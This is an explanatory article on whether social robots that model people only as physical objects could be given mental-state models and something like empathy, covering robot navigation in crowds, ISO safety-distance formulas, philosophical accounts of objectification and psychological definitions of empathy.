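# Can Robots That Treat People as Objects Be Designed to Develop Empathy?

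## What does it mean for a robot to treat a person as an object?

A robot that works among people, such as one that carries parcels along a pavement or linen through a hospital, needs an internal record of the people around it. Engineers commonly build that record from physical quantities such as each person's position, size and speed. Since about 2000, researchers in social robotics, the field that studies machines meant to deal with people directly, have asked whether a robot could also represent what a person sees, believes, wants and feels. Some of them hope for a robot that would respond to those feelings with something like empathy. They often complain that robots treat people as objects. This can be a remark about engineering or a moral accusation, and the two are easy to confuse.

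An *object model* represents a person only by physical quantities. If a delivery robot is rolling towards a woman who has stopped and crouched to look for a dropped key, its model might record an obstacle four metres ahead, half a metre wide and a metre tall, with zero velocity. The robot's planner then predicts that the obstacle will be in the same place two seconds later and plots a path round it. The model may also label the obstacle "person", and the robot may therefore give the woman more room than it would give a litter bin, but the model contains nothing about her mind.

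A *mental-state model* adds entries for what she sees, believes, wants or feels. She wants her key. She is searching the strip beside the kerb, so she presumably believes it fell there. It is actually a metre behind her, where the robot's camera can see it but she can't. These entries change the forecast, because a person searching along a kerb will probably shuffle sideways, and may turn suddenly if she catches sight of the key. They also give the planner reasons for actions that the object model gives no reason to take, such as stopping short of the key or shining a lamp on it.

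The extra entries need no new kind of sensor. The MIT Media Lab's *Leonardo* page, on a small expressive humanoid of the 2000s, describes how the robot worked out what a person was attending to. The software estimated the person's gaze from the direction of her head and followed it to an object. It also kept a running score for every object in view. An object's score rose at each moment when either the person or the robot was looking at it, fell when neither was, and fell further if they were looking at something else. The software treated the object with the highest score as their shared topic. This entry about a mind was therefore a guess computed from head angles and looking times, and it could be wrong, because a woman may face the kerb while thinking about her bus.

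Psychologists call the general ability *theory of mind*. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) takes its definition from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff, who describe it as attributing mental states to oneself and others, and understanding that those states cause behaviour and so help to explain and predict it. People act on what they believe, which may be false. The woman searches by the kerb because she thinks the key is there, but an observer who went only by the key's true position would expect her to turn round.

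### Where the contrast came from

Much of the contrast between robots for things and robots for people comes from Cynthia Breazeal and her group at MIT. Breazeal (2009), in *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, noted that roboticists had traditionally built machines to handle things, and argued that personal robots would have to be adept with people. The Leonardo page explains that this is a large step because the laws of physics govern how an inanimate object behaves, whereas a person's behaviour also depends on a mind. Her earlier robot Kismet was an extreme case of a robot for people. Breazeal (2003), in *Toward sociable robots*, explains that nobody used Kismet to perform a task; she designed it to engage people and eventually to learn from them.

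Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn (2002), in *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots*, set out the classes that the field was then using. Four of them are Breazeal's, and they depend on how well a robot can live up to the social model that people apply to it and how complicated an interaction it can keep going:

- A *socially evocative* robot relies on people's readiness to see a creature in it and to nurture it.
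- A *social interface* robot uses human-like cues such as speech and gesture as a convenient front end, usually with a shallow model of social cognition behind them.
- A *socially receptive* robot is passive but benefits from contact with people, for instance by learning skills through imitation.
- A *sociable* robot seeks people out to satisfy internal aims of its own, and needs a deep model of social cognition to do so.

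Fong and colleagues added three more kinds of social robot. *Socially situated* robots perceive and react to a social environment and must be able to tell social agents from objects. *Socially embedded* robots also have some awareness of how people interact, such as by taking turns. *Socially intelligent* robots show aspects of human social intelligence, based on deep models of human thinking and social competence.

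In this scheme, a robot can seem social without modelling minds. A toy can be socially evocative with no representation of people. The delivery robot can tell the woman from the litter bin, as a socially situated robot must, using only an object model and a label. Fong and colleagues also distinguish designs that simulate the social intelligence of living creatures from "functional" designs that only have to look socially intelligent, and they point out that a functional design may be enough for a short encounter. They judged that robots that bond with people and show empathy and true understanding were still a distant goal.

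In *Designing Socially Intelligent Robots*, Breazeal (2005) gives practical reasons for going further. Some concern users. Older people often reject useful assistive devices that make them feel feeble, and people tend to understand a self-moving machine in social terms whether or not its makers planned for that. She also argues that emotion is useful to whoever has it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damaged emotional systems who performed normally on standard cognitive tests but kept repeating investments that had lost them money, seemingly because they attached no bad feeling to the choice. Breazeal expects that a robot with some mechanism for marking what matters would likewise set its priorities better than one without. This is an argument by analogy from human patients, and the paper reports no comparison of robots with and without such a mechanism. Breazeal states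 that whether a robot can feel human emotions is irrelevant to her purposes.

A sentence often attributed to Breazeal alone says that robots treat us as objects or, at best, deal with us as socially impaired people would. It appears in the introductions of two 2004 papers, each with nine authors. *Working Collaboratively with Humanoid Robots* (Breazeal, Brooks and colleagues, 2004) states it without qualification. *Humanoid Robots as Cooperative Partners for People* (Breazeal, Brooks and colleagues, 2004) softens it with "generally speaking" and describes the objects as "obstacles to be navigated around". Neither paper supports the claim with a survey or measurement, and both present the robot Leonardo as a remedy. The sentence is good evidence of how one leading group saw the robots of its day, but it does not establish how robots represent people now.

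Under that sentence, the two papers list what robots in 2004 failed to do, which is more useful than the sentence itself. The robots were unaware of people's goals, so they could not adjust their help when the goals changed. They did not turn their attention to whatever interested a person. They did not recognize that people who see a scene from different places learn different things about it, so they did not pass on information that a person lacked. They were also unaware of feelings, so they could not tell which task was most urgent to the person they were helping. Nearly every item has a counterpart in the pavement example, where the robot can see the key but does not represent the fact that the woman cannot.

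The second paper also connects this question to learning. In *reinforcement learning*, a machine tries out actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Breazeal and colleagues object that a robot with many possible situations and actions would need far too many trials. They propose that it learn from a human teacher, which requires it to understand what the teacher means. Two decades of faster computers and simulators have weakened the objection about trials, but another difficulty remains. If designers reward the delivery robot for arriving on time and penalise it for collisions, it may well learn to slow down near crouching figures because they sometimes move abruptly. That rule links a body shape to a movement, so it could produce driving that looks considerate without the robot representing a lost key or a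 worried owner.

### The moral sense of the phrase

The 2004 list describes robots that collaborate poorly or learn slowly. When the MIT group complained that robots treated people as objects, it meant this in a *representational* sense, that the robot's model of a person contains no mental states. In the *moral* sense, treating people as objects means using them as mere things. Breazeal later combines both senses in Darden Ideas to Action's *Rise of Social Robots*, where she calls for AI that can "understand us as people and treat us as people". But understanding someone is different from treating her well, and philosophers have worked out in some detail what treating her well involves.

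Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, starts from feminist debates about pornography and asks what it means to treat a human being as an object. She identifies seven ways of doing so, none of which implies any of the others. The differences are easiest to see in ordinary things. A ballpoint pen is a tool, belongs to someone, and can be replaced by any other pen. A Monet painting also belongs to someone, but no other painting can replace it, and nobody may scratch it. Treating a pen as a tool is not wrong, because only a person can be objectified. Nussbaum does not condemn every instance of objectification, since much depends on context and consent.

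Her list applies very unevenly to the delivery robot. A useful comparison is a con artist who phones a woman, poses as her bank's security officer and talks her into moving her savings.

| Nussbaum's form of objectification | The trickster | The delivery robot with an object model |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality: using someone as a tool | Yes, to get money | No; the woman is in its way and of no use to it |
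| Denial of autonomy: treating someone as lacking self-determination | Yes; the lie takes the real decision away from her | Her choices do not appear in the model, though the robot overrides none of them |
| Inertness: treating someone as lacking agency | No; the fraud depends on her acting | In part; she has a velocity but no aims |
| Fungibility: treating someone as interchangeable | Yes; any customer with savings would do | Yes; anything with the same label, size and speed gets the same path |
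| Violability: treating someone as open to breaking or breaking into | Arguably, if her private affairs count | No; the planner keeps clear of her body |
| Ownership: treating someone as property | No | No |
| Denial of subjectivity: treating someone's feelings as needing no consideration | Yes; he reads her fear closely and gives it no weight | Her feelings do not appear in the model |

The trickster's fraud depends on modelling his victim's mind well. He has to know what she believes about her bank, what frightens her, and how long the fear will last before she thinks of ringing her daughter. So a rich model of a person's mental states does not prevent objectification in the moral sense, and the trickster uses such a model to objectify his victim. Malice can depend on the same ability. Tarasenko-Struc (2021) quotes the philosopher Kate Manne on Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California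 in 2014 after recording his hatred of women. Manne observes that Rodger credited the women he hated with subjectivity, preferences and a capacity for love, and his resentment depended on seeing them as human.

Conversely, a lift door cannot tell people from objects, yet if it never closes on anyone, it is hard to find a person it has used as a mere thing. Its motor reverses whenever something interrupts a beam of light across the doorway. The mechanism represents only whether the beam is broken, so a suitcase and a child register identically.

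The door does not objectify passengers under Nussbaum's last test, even though it takes nobody's feelings into account. Her test is about treating feelings as something that *need not* be taken into account, which is a judgement about what matters, and a door makes no judgements. The people who specified the beam did make one, which was that passengers should not be hurt. Similarly, a firm could give its delivery robots a bare object model and a generous clearance out of regard for pedestrians. It could also install a mental-state model to pick out timid pedestrians, who will jump aside, and send the robots straight at them. Any objectification in these cases is the firm's, at least for as long as the robots have no attitudes of their own.

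A distinction made by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson helps clarify what it would be for a robot to have such attitudes. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) tried to reconcile the opposing sides in the dispute over free will by looking at how people ordinarily respond to one another. Someone who takes the *participant attitude* is involved with the other person and responds to that person's good or ill will with gratitude, resentment, hurt feelings or forgiveness. Someone who takes the *objective attitude* sees the other person as a case to manage, treat or train. The woman would resent a neighbour who kicked her key down a drain out of spite, but if a two-year-old did it, she would move the child away from the drain. The Open University's guide to the lecture gives a child and an addict as examples of people towards whom Strawson thinks the objective attitude is appropriate.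 It adds that some ways of dealing with a person become impossible once these reactive feelings have gone.

The objective attitude differs from an object model. A psychiatrist may take the objective attitude towards a deluded patient while tracking the patient's beliefs more closely than any friend does. The attitude doesn't have to be cold either. Strawson allows that it can include pity and even some kinds of love, and Sommers argues in *The Objective Attitude* that it is much less bleak than Strawson and others suppose. A robot that predicts the woman's next step from her beliefs about the key has a mental-state model, but it is still only managing her. To take the participant attitude, the robot would have to care whether she meant well or ill, and a better model of her beliefs would not make it care. It is doubtful that today's delivery robot takes even the objective attitude, because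 in people that attitude involves setting aside ordinary reactions such as resentment and gratitude, which the robot does not have.

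## How do today's robots represent the people around them?

A robot that moves among people usually detects each person, tracks them, predicts where they will go, and plans its own movement around that prediction. Each step passes a few numbers to the next, so the plan lacks anything the early steps leave out.

### From sensor readings to a path

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) describes a robot that crossed a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The researchers hung three stereo cameras over the floor. Their software removed the unchanging background from the images, which left clouds of points where people stood, and grouped the points into one blob per person. About twenty times a second, it matched the blobs to those in the previous image to produce a track for each diner, which is a list of positions and times. The navigation program received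 only the five tracks most likely to end in a collision. It represented each of these diners as a moving point, with no information about whether she was carrying hot soup or waving to a friend.

Some newer systems record far more about the body. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a factory arm whose camera software fits 18 key points to a worker's body. The controller represents each point by its position, velocity and acceleration in three dimensions, which gives 162 numbers per person, all of them physical quantities. Other systems keep less information. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) adds up workers' positions over time into a heatmap of the floor and uses it to propose better safety zones. It hardly matters for this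 purpose which worker stood where.

The simplest prediction is that a person will keep moving at the same speed in the same direction. The planner then looks for a path that avoids the predicted positions. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), in nearly every study of robot navigation among people before 2010, the robot predicted first and acted afterwards. The prediction therefore describes what people would do if the robot were not there.

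### The safety distance for industrial robots

Factories use an object model in its purest form. In *speed and separation monitoring*, a robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the two can touch. The rules for it come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published in 2016. It defines the protective separation distance as the shortest distance it permits between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. The distance is a sum:

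S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a worker walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards her at 1.0 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a halt over 0.3 seconds.

| Term | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
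| S_r | How far the robot moves before it begins to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance: how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it | 0.10 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | 1.09 m |

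The specification states the three motion terms more generally, as integrals of speed over time. With constant approach speeds and even braking, these integrals reduce to the products in the table. Marvel and Norcross discuss the general equation in detail in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. A system that measures the worker's speed can use the measured value. Otherwise, the survey *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 metres per second as the assumed speed. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) notes that factories typically do not monitor the worker's speed.

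ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the new edition of the standard ISO 10218-2, has since absorbed most of the 2016 specification. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and report that the distance formulas moved into Annex L, a binding part of the standard. However, the standard applies only to industrial workplaces and excludes service robots in places open to the public, such as the delivery robot on the pavement.

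Engineers often turn the distance into zones on the floor. The robot cell in *Data-Driven Configuration* has an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm stops when someone enters the inner field and runs at full speed when both fields are empty. Between the two boundaries, its speed rises linearly with the person's distance. If the boundaries were at 1.1 and 2.1 metres, the arm would run at half speed with a worker 1.6 metres away.

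No term in the formula describes what the worker wants. S is 1.09 metres whether she is coming to collect a part or walking past looking at her phone. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a protocol for checking such systems, assumes the worst case, in which the person heads straight for the robot, whatever the person intends.

The formula ignores what the worker intends, which is an advantage in a safety rule. A rule that let the arm come closer whenever the robot judged that the worker intended to stop would fail if the judgement was wrong, or if it was right but she tripped. An inspector can measure a reaction time or a braking distance, but has no comparable way to measure an intention. The formula also protects people whose intentions are hard to read just as well as it protects everyone else.

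The calculation still depends on its physical assumptions. It assumes a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, and a worker running at 3 metres per second would raise S_h to 1.20 metres and the total to 1.65 metres. The distance also depends on the robot. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the robot reacts 60 milliseconds more slowly, brakes more weakly and senses less precisely. The required distance grows by 0.956 metres, of which 0.70 metres comes from the weaker brakes. The new total is about 2.86 metres, so a person 2 metres away, who had been outside the limit, is now well within it.

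Published examples can underestimate how far a robot should stay from a person. *Proximity Perception* calculates a distance of 0.236 metres for a common robot arm moving at 5 metres per second, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person. The calculation assumes that the arm stops in a tenth of a second and within 5 centimetres. Braking at a constant rate from that speed over that time would take 25 centimetres, which raises the distance to 0.436 metres.

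Caution also greatly reduces how much work a robot completes. In a simulation of 15,000 seconds, Parma and colleagues tested a conventional controller that assumed a constant walking speed. The robot ran at 15 per cent of normal speed on average and completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. With a controller that used the measured acceleration of the worker's body, it completed 994 laps but often strayed from the intended path, and the researchers designed another version to keep such detours small. The gain came from representing the worker's movement better, though none of the controllers represented why she was moving.

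### Why a cautious robot freezes

On its web page, Eindhoven University of Technology's *Social Robotics Lab* describes the most basic robot as one that steers round people with enough clearance, and argues that treating people as objects with a size and a position is not enough. A car, for instance, has to recognise that someone at a zebra crossing means to cross. A factory can mark out a zone and tell workers to keep away, but a robot in a crowd has to get through it. Treating people as objects can fail even at avoiding them in a dense crowd, because it leaves the robot with nowhere to go.

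*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot* problem. When the robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every path ahead as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements.

Suppose the delivery robot, 60 centimetres wide, meets two people walking towards it side by side on a pavement 3 metres wide. They are 90 centimetres apart, with less space on either side. The robot's forecast allows each person to drift sideways by up to 30 centimetres a second. After three seconds, each could be anywhere in a band 2.3 metres wide, and the two bands together cover the pavement. The planner finds no safe path, so the robot stops. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this spread of possible positions an *uncertainty explosion* and counts it as one cause of freezing.

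Trautman and Krause argue that a robot can freeze even with perfect forecasts of each individual, because those forecasts treat people's movements as independent of the robot's. Suppose the robot knew for certain that both people would walk straight ahead if it weren't there, and it had to leave 30 centimetres on each side of itself. It would need a gap of 1.2 metres, but the gap is 90 centimetres, so it would still stop. The forecast omits that each person would shift over a little as the robot came near, as people do for one another all day. Their broader conclusion, that uncertainty and poor individual forecasts have little to do with freezing, goes too far as a description of every stuck robot, since uncertainty alone can make the pavement appear blocked.

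*Frozone* (2020) computes a zone where a robot might freeze or get in people's way, and steers the robot away from it. The method lowered the rate of freezing in tests, but it cannot prevent freezing altogether unless people cooperate. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost* tackles both freezing and the difficulty robots have in locating themselves in crowds. A robot often works out its position from landmarks such as walls and doorways. The software that does this treats people mainly as things that block the view, and a dense crowd can hide every landmark.

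### Planning for people who react

Later planners allow for people's reactions, but they can do this without modelling people's mental states. Suppose the pizza counter in the cafeteria has closed, and a diner walking towards it hasn't yet seen the sign. A model that includes her belief that the counter is open can predict that she will keep going until she sees the sign, then turn round. A motion forecast can extend her path, and with enough data it may learn that people near a closed counter tend to turn round, but it doesn't represent what she knows.

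The *social-force model*, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995, treats a pedestrian as if forces were acting on her. One force pulls her towards the speed and direction she would choose on an empty floor. Its strength is the difference between her preferred and current velocities, divided by a reaction time. If she prefers 1.3 metres per second, is moving at 1.0 and has a reaction time of half a second, she speeds up at 0.6 metres per second squared. Other forces push her away from walls and other people, more strongly the closer they are. A planner that treats the robot as another source of repulsion will predict that people move aside for it.

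Helbing and Molnár presented the forces in their social force model as a measure of a person's inner motivations. The model does represent a simple kind of desire, because a pedestrian's preferred velocity records where she is trying to go as well as where she is going. But it doesn't represent what she knows. A diner heading for a pizza counter keeps that destination until someone changes it by hand, and the same equations would describe a suitably programmed trolley.

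*Joint prediction* goes further by forecasting the robot and the people together. Trautman and colleagues start with a separate probability forecast for each agent's path, the robot's included. They then multiply the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair of agents at each moment:

1 − α / exp(d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two agents, α sets how strongly the model penalises closeness, and h sets the safety margin. If α is 0.99 and h² is 0.25, the factor is 0.01 for two agents in the same spot, 0.87 at a distance of one metre and 0.98 at two. Combinations in which people and the robot collide therefore become very improbable, while combinations in which everyone gives way slightly remain likely. The robot finds the most probable combination, which includes a prediction of its own path as a member of the crowd. It takes the next step on that path,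 observes what people actually do, and repeats the calculation.

The cafeteria experiment tested whether this helps. The robot had to travel 6 metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, through diners who followed no script. At first the diners barely noticed it, so the researchers bulked it out to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. They collected 488 runs over about three months. At densities near one person per square metre, the fullest version of the joint planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A widely used reactive planner, which chooses among the robot's available movements at each instant, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

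These results come from one cafeteria, and the method's inventors ran the test. A human operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how diners behaved, although the researchers tried to keep conditions the same for every planner. Still, the results show that a robot can move better among people by expecting them to make room.

Trautman and colleagues do not show that their robot represented anyone's intentions. Their model gives each diner "goals", but these are patches of floor, each with a probability attached. They found the patches by dividing the floor into a grid, recording where people lingered, and grouping the busiest cells. These goals improve the forecast of where a diner will walk, but the model does not represent pizza or hunger. Its factor for cooperation represents only the tendency of paths to keep apart. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation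 in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) replaces assumptions like these with a model learned from recordings of pedestrians. This should make the robot's paths look more natural, but it is still a model of paths.

Some planners also account for the robot's own effect on people and make use of it. In a summary of his research, Trautman writes that by capitalising on human cooperation, "robots can shape the future to their benefit". In 2016 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied a similar idea to self-driving cars. Their software assumed that a human driver would choose the path that scored best on a reward function, which they had learned from recorded driving and which covered factors including speed and keeping in lane. Before each move, the car calculated how such a driver would respond. In simulation it cut in ahead of a human driver because it predicted that he would brake, and at a crossing it edged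 backwards so that the human would go first.

This model comes closest to representing what a person wants, because its reward function ranks outcomes that the driver may never reach. It still fails the closed counter test because the modelled driver already knows what the car is about to do, so he can't be mistaken about it or fail to notice it. Other researchers have built the additional methods needed to infer what a person believes.

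### Robots run by vision-language-action models

Engineers can check whether the models described so far represent a mental state by reading their lists of variables, but this doesn't work for a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Engineers typically build one by taking a network trained on images and text from the internet and training it further on recordings of robots under human control. Helix, which the company Figure announced in February 2025 for its humanoid robots, pairs a slower network that interprets the scene and the instruction with a faster one that drives the upper body.

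Such a network cuts each image into patches and converts each patch into a long list of numbers. Any information about a person is spread across these lists, and the network need not have a separate variable for her position, let alone her beliefs. It might still represent a good deal about people, because text on the internet describes them as waiting, reaching or looking for something, and early training on that text gives the network material for telling these apart. The later training, however, rewards movements that match those of the human operator. If operators often paused when someone else reached for the same cup, detecting the reach would help the network match their movements. But this stage of training does not favour keeping track of people if every recording shows a robot alone at a table.

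Developers judge robot control models mainly by how often they complete tasks such as picking up, sorting and folding things. These scores don't show whether a model represents what a person nearby has seen. A researcher could try to test this in one case by training a small classifier to predict, from the network's internal numbers, whether a person in view watched someone move a cup. If the classifier succeeded, the information would be present. The researcher would then have to alter those numbers and see whether the robot's arm moved differently, because a network can carry information without using it.

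Other recent designs keep the older chain of steps and add a language model to help guide the robot's movement. *VLM-Social-Nav*, which Daeun Song and colleagues released in 2024, gives a vision-language model the robot's camera image and prompts it to suggest a movement, such as slowing down and keeping to the right. The path planner then penalizes paths that depart from the suggestion. The language model may well be able to describe a person in the image as lost or in a hurry, but the planner receives only the suggested movement.

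Fluent language can make this gap hard to notice. Prescott and Robillard (2020) warned in *Are friends electric?* that a social robot can seem to talk like an adult while understanding its situation less well than a two-year-old. Language models have improved since then, and the comparison may no longer be fair to the best of them. The warning still applies wherever one component handles conversation and another controls movement, because an apt remark about someone's mood doesn't show that the robot takes that mood into account when it moves.

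In factories, the safety equipment around a humanoid robot uses much less information than the robot's cameras provide. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies a robot behind a light curtain, a row of beams that a person breaks when entering. The required distance is S = K × T + C, where K is a fixed approach speed of 1.6 metres per second for a walking body or 2.0 for a reaching arm, T is the time the whole system takes to stop, and C allows for how far someone can reach before the curtain detects them. For a humanoid, T depends on how the robot balances and where it is in its stride, and the robot may itself be walking towards the curtain. The paper therefore presents its distance as a worst-case bound and does not claim that it is certified. The curtain represents people much as the lift door does, by whether something has broken a beam. The robot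 would have to stop even if its network, as might one day be possible, recognised that a worker was reaching in to take a heavy part from it.

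## What would empathy mean in a machine?

Suppose engineers extended a hospital linen robot's object model so that it could record that the man in bed four was frightened. Whether this would make the robot at all empathic depends on what empathy is, which researchers have never settled. De Vignemont and Singer (2006) remark in *The empathic brain* that there are probably nearly as many definitions of empathy as people working on the topic. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use one word for several different responses.

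### Five responses to a frightened man

The man in bed four is having an operation in the morning. He keeps asking what time it is, and he has read his consent form three times.

A nurse notices that a patient always turns back to the page about the anaesthetic, and works out that he is afraid of not waking up. This is *cognitive empathy*, which means knowing what another person is thinking or feeling. The nurse can know that he is afraid while feeling calm herself.

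As he talks, her chest tightens. She is a little afraid because he is, and she knows the fear is about his operation. This is *affective empathy*, in which one individual's feeling causes a matching state in another.

*Emotional contagion* is catching another's emotion without recognizing that it is theirs. De Vignemont and Singer's example is a baby who cries because other babies are crying. The same thing happens to the patient in the next bed, who has been half listening to the unsteady voice. He grows restless and thinks the hospital supper is the cause.

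The man's visiting brother finds the fear so hard to watch that he goes to buy coffee nobody wants. Psychologists call this *personal distress*, which means being upset by another person's distress and wanting relief for oneself.

Later the nurse phones the anaesthetist and asks her to spend ten minutes at the bedside. If the nurse does this because she wants the man to have an easier night, she is showing *empathic concern*, which means being moved to improve someone else's condition for their sake.

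It can be hard to tell these two motives apart from a single act. The brother might also have phoned the anaesthetist simply to make the fear stop. Giving someone an easy way out helps to separate the motives, because a person who only wants relief will usually take it.

### Four conditions, applied to a robot

De Vignemont and Singer prefer a narrow definition. On their account, someone empathises when she is in an affective state, it resembles another person's, it arose from observing or imagining that person's state, and she knows that person is its source. The nurse who calmly works out what the man fears is taking his perspective rather than empathising, because she is not in an affective state. Someone who feels sorry for a jealous friend without being jealous is sympathising, because the two states don't match. The patient in the next bed isn't empathising either, because he doesn't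 know where his unease came from.

These four conditions define affective empathy, and they don't require kindness. The nurse could meet them all and still go home without helping. In *Can I Feel Your Pain?*, Malinowska (2021) broadens the definition to include bodily sensations such as pain and touch, following a criticism by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. She also requires the empathiser to be trying to understand the other person's state.

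To apply the conditions to a machine, suppose the linen robot has an internal alarm value between 0 and 1. The value rises when the battery runs low or a motor overheats. A high value makes the robot slow down, drop minor errands and head for its charger. Its designers then connect the camera so that a frightened face also raises the value. When the robot sees the man in bed four, the value rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

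| Condition | What an observer can test from outside | What the robot's workings can show | What depends on feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is in an affective state | Whether its conduct changes in several ways at once | Whether the alarm value drives those changes, and whether they stop when engineers hold it constant | Whether a high value is unpleasant for the robot |
| The state resembles the man's | Whether its conduct fits what he shows or reports | Whether the value rises and falls with his fear, and does for the robot some of what fear does for him | Whether the two states feel alike |
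| His state caused it | Whether the robot reacts to a frightened face but not to a calm one in the same setting | Whether the value stays put when engineers block the camera | Nothing |
| The robot knows that he is the source | Whether it treats his trouble differently from its own | Whether it stores a record of the source and uses it | Whether it is aware of the source, if knowing requires awareness |

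With this wiring, the robot fails the last condition because it has no record of where the alarm came from, so at 0.6 it drives to its charger. It has caught something from the man, much as the patient in the next bed did. If the designers add an entry for the source, such as "patient, bed four", the robot can go and find a nurse instead. But if its planner picks whatever lowers the alarm fastest, it may turn its camera to the wall, much as the brother went for coffee. Concern would require a planner that aimed to improve the man's condition rather than to lower the robot's own alarm.

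Resemblance is the hardest condition to apply, because nobody has settled how close the match must be. De Vignemont and Singer leave open whether both states need only be unpleasant or must also match in intensity and components. Most of the brain-imaging studies of pain they review found that watching someone in pain activated regions involved in the unpleasantness of pain but not those involved in the bodily sensation. But in another experiment, people who watched a needle go deep into someone's hand showed a change specific to the same muscle in their own hand. The robot's alarm resembles the man's fear only in being negative and urgent.

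It is also unclear whether the robot's state should match what the man feels or what he shows. The robot sees only what he shows, and he may be joking while he is terrified. Research on people has a similar weakness. Malinowska points out that experiments on empathy often use photographs of actors pretending to have the emotion.

### The perception-action model

The four conditions define what counts as empathy, but not how it comes about. *Empathy* (Preston and de Waal, 2002) proposed a mechanism called the *perception-action model*. In this model, attending to another's state automatically activates the observer's own representations of that state and situation. Those representations then prime or produce the associated bodily responses, unless something inhibits those responses. When the nurse attends to the man's shaking voice, it activates her own representations of being afraid. Her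 pulse quickens, but her training keeps the fear off her face.

According to the model, empathy should be stronger when the observer has been through something similar. Preston and de Waal cite experiments in which rats reacted to another rat's electric shock even if they had never been shocked, but reacted more strongly if they had, and most strongly if they had been shocked at the same time as the other rat. They also describe rhesus monkeys that could pull either of two chains for food. One chain gave twice as much food but also shocked a monkey in view. Two-thirds of the monkeys came to prefer the other chain. Of the rest, one stopped pulling either chain for 5 days and another for 12. These results show that another animal's distress can outweigh food, but not whether the monkeys wanted to spare the other animal or to avoid seeing its distress.

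Preston and de Waal use "empathy" for everything that depends on this mechanism, including contagion, sympathy, cognitive empathy and helping. De Vignemont and Singer object that such a broad definition makes precise claims impossible, because anyone can answer a counterexample by saying that it depends on the level of empathy. They also doubt that the response is automatic. In one experiment by Singer's group, volunteers played a money game with one fair and one unfair partner, then watched both receive painful stimulation. Both men and women showed pain-related brain activity when the fair partner was in pain. When the unfair partner was in pain, the men showed no such activity. Instead, they showed more activity in an area linked to reward, and this activity was greater in men who expressed a stronger desire for revenge. The result is hard to explain if perception always leads to sharing,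 but it doesn't refute Preston and de Waal, who allow that the response can be inhibited. As of 2006, brain imaging could not show whether the men had suppressed an empathic response or never begun one.

For a machine, the difficult part of the model is the step between perceiving and acting. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) describes artificial agents inspired by the model. One component detects a person's emotion, a controller selects a response, and another component expresses it through a face or voice. If the controller is only a rule that pairs a frightened face with a soft voice, the agent perceives and acts but has nothing of its own linking the two. De Waal and Preston stress in a later review (abstract quoted in Bownds, 2017) that people understand others' emotions through personal, embodied representations, and do so more accurately as they gain experience.

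De Vignemont and Singer give the example of someone who has never had vertigo and meets a person terrified of a drop. She can hardly share a fear she has never felt, and may have to work out what it is like. The linen robot has never dreaded an anaesthetic. Its closest equivalent might be a battery low enough to shut it down.

### Empathy as what a state does

Even if a robot met every one of these conditions that can be checked, people would still disagree about whether it was empathic. One way to examine this disagreement is to consider a doctor near the end of a long shift. She is telling a patient that his tumour is malignant when she sees him glance at the door. She stops, asks who is outside, and fetches his wife before going on. She helps him well, although she feels nothing at all that day.

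On the *functional view*, empathy is whatever plays the role that empathy plays in people. De Vignemont and Singer suggest that this role has two parts. Empathy provides information about what other people will do and about the surroundings, as when someone else's fear signals danger. It also motivates people to cooperate and help. A functionalist would say that a robot has empathy if its internal states do both in roughly the same way. Engineers often start with this view because it gives them something to build. Minoru Asada's work on artificial empathy and the 2017 survey of empathic agents by Ana Paiva and colleagues belong broadly to this tradition.

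A strong argument for the functional view is that simulating some things amounts to doing them. Wales (2020), in *Empathy and Instrumentalization*, gives the standard example of addition, where a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them. But a simulated storm produces no rain. Functionalists think empathy is more like addition, because noticing fear, giving it weight and changing plans are all ways of using information.

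They can also point to how people judge one another. A patient cannot observe his doctor's feelings, so he judges her empathy by what she does. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* makes a related point about medicine, where definitions of empathy usually require only that the clinician understand the patient's feelings and communicate that understanding. Requiring a machine to feel something as well would hold it to a stricter standard than the one applied to clinicians.

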